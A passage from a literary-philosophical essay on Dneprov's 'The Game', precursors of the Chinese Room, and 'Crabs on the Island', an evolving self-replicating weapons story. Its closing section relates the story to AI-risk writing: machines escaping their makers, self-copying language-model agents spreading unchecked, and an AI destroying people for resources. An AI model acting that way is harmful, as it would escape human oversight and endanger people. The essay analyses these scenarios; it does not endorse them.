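This is a pity, because a few paragraphs later Cole describes a related thought experiment of his own from 1984. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew exactly what it was doing. The neurons, he argued, would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understands English, because none of them understands it, but they would be wrong. The cyberneticist who replied to Dneprov had made nearly the same point at least twenty years earlier, with people in place of neurons.

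Azarov's paper for a South African conference on artificial intelligence is the fullest philosophical treatment of the story in English. He argues that Dneprov developed a case against thinking machines comparable to Searle's across this story and his other works. He thinks Dneprov's distinction between organisms and machines could help people who now want to challenge the idea that the brain is a machine.

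Azarov cites "Organisms ≠ Machines", a 2013 paper by the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson. Nicholson argues that a machine serves external purposes, while an organism works to keep itself going. This distinction could support Zarubin's remark about living matter, which is otherwise unsupported. The stadium translated Portuguese because Zarubin wanted it to, and it had no stake in the result, whereas a brain belongs to an organism that has a stake in what the brain does.

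It is less clear that Dneprov believed this. The only other Dneprov work Azarov lists in his references is "Crabs on the Island", where machines reproduce, compete for material and improve over the generations. An author who wanted a firm line between organisms and machines is unlikely to have written that story. Azarov's references don't include Lem, which probably explains why he mistakenly claims that "The Game" received no response.

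Azarov's contrast is a little unfair to Searle as well. He writes that for Searle the human brain is the only machine capable of thinking, but Searle allowed that an artificial machine might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. Searle denied only that running a program was enough to give it those powers.

### Leibniz, Turing and Lem as precursors

The Chinese Room has other possible precursors besides Dneprov's story. The oldest is an argument by the German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who wrote in his *Monadology* of 1714 that nobody can explain perception mechanically. Leibniz imagined a machine that seems to think and feel, enlarged until a person could walk inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz anticipates Searle's conclusion, and his visitor resembles a man looking around the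 Chinese Room. But the visitor only watches, no person does the machine's work, and the machine has no program.

Turing's "paper machine" comes closer to Searle's set-up. In a 1948 report, he described a chess program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand. The person needn't know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stand for chess moves. Human "computers" had worked in much the same way during the war. They followed procedures Turing had written for breaking German codes, and didn't need to know what the procedures were for. The only thing missing from the paper machine is Searle's conclusion, which Turing would have rejected.

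The British philosopher Peter Winch even used Chinese as his example, as Searle later did. He wrote in 1958 that understanding Chinese is not the same as knowing how probable its various words are. His remark is about understanding, though, and doesn't involve a machine.

The case for "The Game" as a precursor of the Chinese Room is that no earlier work is known to combine its three main elements. People carry out a program by hand, the program deals with a language they don't know, and their ignorance is supposed to prove that the machine doesn't think. Turing is the better precursor for the idea of a single person carrying out the program.

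In *Summa Technologiae*, which also retells "The Game", Lem imagined a planet-sized gramophone with perhaps a hundred trillion recorded answers. The sound of a question sets off the right recording, and the machine understands nothing. Picha calls this "a full-blooded precursor to the Chinese Room". He admits that the Gramophone is bigger, stores whole sentences and has no human operator, but thinks these differences don't affect the principle.

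The Gramophone's lack of an operator matters because Searle's argument depends on somebody who can run the program and then say that he didn't understand. Picha himself notes that the Gramophone is identical to a machine that Block described in 1981, now known as Blockhead, which produces sensible conversation by looking up stored replies. The Gramophone is better described as a precursor of Blockhead, although Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already suggested something similar in 1956.

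Lem also used his machine for a different purpose from Searle's. He thought it would fail a proper conversation test. A judge could tell it a joke, see whether it laughed, and later ask it to retell the joke in its own words. No stock of recordings could cover every such exchange. When Lem wrote about Searle in the 1990s, he made the same complaint about the Chinese Room.

Lem also offered a simpler version of the Chinese Room. Someone turns a page of English writing face down and cuts it into oddly shaped pieces, and a second person fits them together by shape alone. This restores the text on the other side, although the second person needn't know it is there. The puzzle is closer to Dneprov's story than to Searle's thought experiment, because Searle's man at least knows that he is handling symbols, while Zarubin's players had no idea that their numbers had anything to do with language.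 Picha doesn't mention Dneprov, so his paper contains no evidence of whether Lem still remembered the story he had retold thirty years before.

Picha draws a dilemma for Searle from Lem's objection. If the room can pass an unrestricted conversation test, it must understand, and if it can't, it is irrelevant to machines that can. The first half assumes what Searle denies, that passing the test is enough for understanding. The second half works against the Gramophone, whose design is fixed, but not against the room, because Searle can work through any program he is given. Language models can now retell and explain a joke from earlier in a conversation, and a person with enough paper and time could do their arithmetic by hand. Lem's objection does apply to Zarubin's stadium, which could only translate.

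## "Crabs on the Island" in writing on machine evolution and AI risk

Philosophers took up "The Game" because it resembles Searle's argument. "Crabs on the Island" has had different readers, mostly bloggers, a zoologist and two historians of artificial life, the field that tries to build or simulate living systems. Some of them treat the story as an early warning about artificial intelligence, though the crabs aren't very intelligent and Cookling's trouble comes from the way he breeds them.

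### What happens on the island

Cookling and the narrator, Bud, land with ten crates. Cookling says they have come to test Darwin's theory. Bud thinks this is a lie because Cookling has just rubbed his neck, which he always does before lying. Cookling's explanation is true but incomplete, since the experiment is also a weapons test.

In the Mir translation, seven of the crates hold only ingots of iron, copper and zinc. The two men spend three days carting these around the island, which is less than two miles across. They leave some heaps with all three metals and others with only one, and Bud buries part of the supply. The last crate contains the crab. It weighs ten pounds at most and has six jointed claws, eyes at the front and back, and two pairs of tentacles that lead into its mouth. A mirror on its back turns towards the sun, and when Bud's shadow falls on the crab, it walks back into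 the light.

The first copy appears overnight. Cookling explains that lathes already make parts for other lathes, and that he has simply designed a machine that makes a complete copy of itself. He wants to release such crabs in enemy territory, where they would cut up tanks and guns and turn them into more crabs. Bud asks how anyone would keep the crabs from doing the same to their own side's weapons. In Schlock Value's retelling, Cookling leaves that problem for later.

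The ingots don't last long. Suppose each of the seven crates held 500 pounds of metal, which is only a guess. The total of 3,500 pounds would make 350 crabs of ten pounds each. If every crab makes one copy per round, a single crab becomes 256 after eight rounds, and too little metal remains to complete a ninth. Ten times as much metal would allow only three more rounds. Even at one round a day, the crabs would use up the ingots well before the schooner returns on the twentieth day.

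When the ingots run out, the crabs start to take one another apart, as Cookling planned. He knows his design could be better, and he would rather let the crabs improve it than do the work himself in a laboratory. The crabs also go after the tinned food, so the men move their supplies into the sea, and crabs with longer legs begin to appear. The crabs ignore Bud but keep chasing Cookling, until a very large one kills him for the metal in his mouth. Bud collapses from hunger and thirst and wakes on the schooner.

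Schlock Value describes the metal as fillings, but in the Mir text Cookling has steel false teeth. Dneprov prepares for this in the opening scene, where Cookling laughs at Bud, showing a mouthful of false teeth, and then insists that they really are going to test Darwin.

### What the crabs evolve to do

Natural selection needs things that copy themselves, differences that pass from one generation to the next, and unequal survival. If every crab worked from the same blueprint, a crab that happened to have long claws would still make copies with ordinary ones, and the change would not accumulate. Lines of similar crabs appear in the story, so each crab must be copying its own build, including any mistakes.

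*Artificial life* (2021), a survey of the field, describes three kinds of replicating machine: standard replicators, which only copy themselves; evolvable replicators, which also change by natural selection; and machines that make other goods as they replicate. A weapon that eats enemy tanks only needs to be a standard replicator. In Dneprov's story, Cookling wanted a weapon that would improve, so he needed the copying to be inexact, which meant giving up control over what the crabs became.

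In "Crabs on the Island", all the crabs run on sunlight and need batteries to keep moving after dark. At one point a small, light type appears that has lost its batteries. These crabs are quick, and for a day they swarm over their rivals and dominate the island. When the sun sets they stop, and bigger, slower crabs that still have batteries eat them.

This could happen if the crabs reproduce quickly. Suppose a heavy crab takes two hours to make a copy and a light one takes an hour and a half. In twelve hours of daylight, the heavy type produces six generations and the light type eight, so the ratio of light crabs to heavy ones grows about fourfold. A battery only adds weight during the day, and selection can't keep a part because it will be useful later, so by sunset most of the crabs may have lost the battery they need at night.

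The small crabs' lack of a battery is fatal only while some rival still has one. If every crab on the island had lost its batteries, they would all have stopped at sunset and started again in the morning. An engineer who tested the crabs one at a time, or only by day, would probably have picked the small type as the best design.

Cookling makes a similar mistake on a larger scale. While the ingots last, the crabs that copy themselves fastest become the most common. After that the main source of metal is other crabs, so the successful ones are those that can take others apart without being taken apart themselves. Cookling wants machines that destroy an enemy's weapons, and he assumes that a crab that beats other crabs will also be good against tanks. Perhaps it would be, but the island has no tanks to test this on, and an army of these crabs might stay where it landed and take each other apart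 for metal.

Cookling expects the kind of result a breeder gets, but he leaves selection to the crabs' struggle with one another. A breeder who wants fast horses races them and decides which ones may reproduce. Cookling could similarly have put out scrap tanks and destroyed any crab that preferred other crabs to the tanks.

The crabs' size also works against him. The island has a limited amount of metal, so bigger crabs mean fewer crabs. The 3,500 pounds of metal that would make 350 of the original model would make only three half-ton crabs. Having so few copies also leaves less variation for selection to work on, so improvement slows. The last crab Bud sees has a mouth almost half the size of its body, which suits it to eating other crabs. A swarm of light, quick crabs might have made a better weapon, but the one that had already evolved on the island was gone overnight.

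Schlock Value's reviewer notices that the crabs never cooperate and links this to their asexual reproduction. I would expect the opposite in living things, because close relatives often help one another and clones are as closely related as possible. Some aphids, for example, reproduce by cloning and have soldiers that defend the colony. A better explanation is that the crabs have no way to recognise their relatives and nothing to eat but one another.

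The reviewer also offers two readings of the ending, in which the captain asks about the enormous machine on the beach and Bud says there is no need to take it along. Bud may expect the crabs to find their own way off the island, or he may be giving up on the experiment. The crabs' longer legs are some evidence for the first reading, but the second seems more likely because wading after tins is much easier than crossing an ocean with no metal in it.

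### The story's readers online

English readers began to find Dneprov's stories again around 2018, when free copies were circulating online. On 22 February 2018, Boing Boing's *Some free short stories from Soviet-era science fiction author Anatoly Dneprov* linked to scans at the Internet Archive. It called his ideas about self-replicating machines "eerie to the point of disbelief", but the stories it discussed by name were "The Purple Mummy" and "The Maxwell Equations". On 20 September, Larque Press posted a short notice of the crab story, drawing the moral that playing Mother Nature is not for the ill equipped.

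The story itself became easier to find in January 2019. On 13 January, The Mitr posted *The Molecular Cafe* on the Mir Titles archive, a site for Soviet books in English, with links to two copies. Twelve days later, the literary blog Biblioklept reprinted the opening of the story and linked to the rest. The blog called it "sixties Soviet sci-fi", though only the translation dates from the sixties.

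Schlock Value reviewed the story on 4 July 2021. The reviewer found the crabs strikingly modern, because most fictional robots of the 1950s were lumbering, and thought Dneprov had described the mechanics of evolution well. In a comment, one of the people who had read the story at school remembered it as "a story about artificial intelligence gone awry".

The reviewer also agreed with an online encyclopedia that Dneprov's predictions about artificial intelligence and self-replicating machines were "uncanny", at least in this story. That is generous, because although Dneprov was right about how such machines would evolve, nobody has built one that collects scattered metal and assembles complete copies of itself, and the story contains no predictions about machines that can reason.

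Some online summaries describe a different story. In one blog's summary, the crabs arrive to do construction work, eat everything on the island and then replicate beyond it. In Dneprov's story, Cookling wants nothing built except crabs, and they never leave the island. The blog's summary also omits the competition between the crabs, which turns a story about evolution into one about machines that multiply too fast. The same blog reproduced another summary, apparently written by a chatbot, in which scientists test nuclear weapons and the island's crabs start behaving strangely, but the blogger marked that one as wrong.

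In his *Nautilus* article *How intelligent could life be without natural selection?*, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum uses the story to introduce a question about life on other planets. He calls the pessimism of such fiction unfounded. He argues that resources are limited, so even the crabs must run out of materials, and that something will evolve to eat them. He adds that nothing in the night sky suggests that any organism has spread across the universe in this way.

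These are good reasons to doubt that replicators would consume the universe, but Dneprov doesn't suggest that they would. His crabs do run out of metal, and something does evolve to eat them. Both happen before Cookling dies and contribute to his death, so a limit on the total number of crabs does little to protect people on the island.

Kershenbaum then asks what would happen if the replicators were intelligent and could look for new resources, improve themselves on purpose and learn from earlier generations. He compares this to human culture, in which people pass on what they learn without waiting for their genes to change. The crabs can do none of this. They can't work out that they will need batteries at night, and a crab that survives the night can't tell the others how it did.

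### Earlier stories about evolving machines

The main scholarly discussion is in *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), by Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, who study artificial life. Its chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* has a few sentences on Dneprov and reproduces three illustrations from the 1958 magazine, showing the landing, the crabs' arms race and Cookling's death. Taylor and Dorin say that the experiment works, though not in the way the inventor had envisaged, and that the story "has echoes of" Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953).

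In Dick's story, the Western side in a long war builds killer robots that can repair and manufacture themselves. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach, so people leave them to reproduce on their own, and they begin to produce new varieties that look human. Both stories are about weapons that make more of themselves and escape their makers' control. Dneprov could have known Dick's story, but there is no evidence that he did, and Taylor and Dorin don't claim that he did.

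The two stories differ in how the machines change. Dick's robots design their offspring, as do the machines in earlier stories by the British writer S. Fowler Wright and the American John W. Campbell. The comparison below relies on Taylor and Dorin's summaries for every story except Dneprov's.

| Story | How the machines change | What happens to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Wright, "Automata" (1929) | They design their offspring | They die out |
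| Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | They design better machines to fight off an invasion | They die out in the invasion, and a machine survives |
| Campbell, "The Machine" (1935) | One machine has the task of making better versions of itself | They lose their abilities, and the machine leaves |
| Dick, "Second Variety" (1953) | They design new kinds of killer robot | They may be giving way to a new species |
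| Dneprov, "Crabs on the Island" (1958) | They make copying errors, then eat one another | Cookling dies and Bud survives |

Taylor and Dorin call "Second Variety" the most explicit treatment of machine reproduction and evolution in early science fiction. If evolution means natural selection, "Crabs on the Island" fits that description better, because no crab plans an improvement. Dneprov shows a type of crab appearing by accident, spreading and dying out within a day, and he explains why. None of the other stories in the table depicts evolution this way.

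Dneprov wasn't the first to imagine machines evolving by natural selection. The economist Alfred Marshall described the idea in a talk at Cambridge in about 1867, in a passage that Taylor and Dorin (2018) quote in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. Marshall imagines a machine that makes others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would get fuel most easily and stay active longest, so natural selection would be "in full operation". But Marshall's paper wasn't published until 1994, so Dneprov can't have found the idea there. Samuel Butler had also applied Darwin's theory to machines in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, although his machines mostly needed people to build them.

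The British scientist J. D. Bernal came close to Cookling's plan in 1929. He expected people to create artificial life and use it as a helper, "not allowed to evolve freely except for experimental purposes". Dneprov's experimenters have to live where their experiment takes place, on a remote island with one schooner, though the island might otherwise seem a sensible location.

The 2018 paper doesn't mention Dneprov. Taylor and Dorin say they searched mainly in English, but this doesn't fully explain the omission, because English translations had existed for fifty years. Lack of space may be a better explanation. The paper is a short version of material from their book, and it also leaves out Robert Sheckley's "The Necessary Thing" (1955), which the book names in the same sentence as Dneprov's crabs. Taylor and Dorin probably regarded both stories as minor examples.

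That may be why they missed how well Dneprov fits one of their themes. They write that, of the writers in their 2018 review, only the Czech playwright Karel Čapek engages significantly with controlling how robots reproduce. In his play *R.U.R.* (1920), the robots can't make more robots without a secret formula. Cookling has similar control because he decides how much metal to bring. But cutting off the supply doesn't stop his crabs, because they can take metal from each other.

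### The missing citations in work on AI risk

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led a research group on the dangers of advanced AI, posted a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe (lukeprog, 2012). It runs from Butler in 1863 to 1993 and includes several works of fiction, among them *R.U.R.* and Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), but nothing by Dneprov. Commenters didn't suggest him either, although one proposed the film *The Terminator*.

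Muehlhauser called the timeline incomplete and wanted only new ideas, so the omission of "Crabs on the Island" isn't surprising. He could have justified including it alongside Williamson's story, in which robots ordered to protect people from harm end up interfering with everything people do. Williamson's robots carry out a badly chosen instruction, whereas Cookling gives his crabs no instruction about people and sets up a competition that rewards something he didn't intend.

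No paper, book or forum post on AI risk seems to cite "Crabs on the Island". One could still exist, most likely in work on autonomous weapons or in studies of Soviet fiction, where the story would be an obvious example. So far, mostly bloggers and their readers have linked the story to AI. Taylor and Dorin place it in the history of self-replicating machines and connect that history as a whole with current debates about AI.

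Some recent arguments about AI are close to Dneprov's. *Why AI risk might not be about superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the danger lies in fast variation on a huge scale. People couldn't examine all the variants in time, and sooner or later one would be destructive, without any decision to harm anybody. Cookling has the same problem after a few days, when new types of crab appear faster than he can study them.

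*The selfish machine*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite case, that a system not shaped by natural selection need not want to dominate anyone, however intelligent it is. It argues that people tend to project their own Darwinian drives onto AI because people, like gorillas, are products of natural selection. The crabs are not a counterexample, because natural selection did shape them. The story adds that selection can make a machine dangerous without much intelligence or any wish to dominate.

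How far this applies to AI depends on whether AI systems copy themselves, vary and compete. Companies normally choose which models to train and release, which is closer to breeding than to Cookling's method. The worry applies more directly to AI agents that could spread by themselves. *Personality Self-Replicators*, by eggsyntax, describes agents that consist of a few text files and rely on a language model for reasoning. Such an agent can copy itself much more easily than a large model can, and unlike the crabs, it needs no metal to do so. But computers normally copy files exactly, so these agents would evolve only if something changed the text and the changes affected which agents spread.

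Most of the entries in Muehlhauser's timeline are about machines that outthink people, but Dneprov's story has no such machine. In 1959, a year after the story, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design a better one, which would lead to an "explosion" of further improvements. Dneprov's crabs improve only by accident, and they can get worse in the same way. They don't deceive Cookling or make plans against him.

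The closest match in later writing is probably a 2008 remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on AI risk. He said that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Cookling dies for the same kind of reason, but the crab that kills him only needs to be able to detect steel, while Yudkowsky was talking about a superhuman intelligence.
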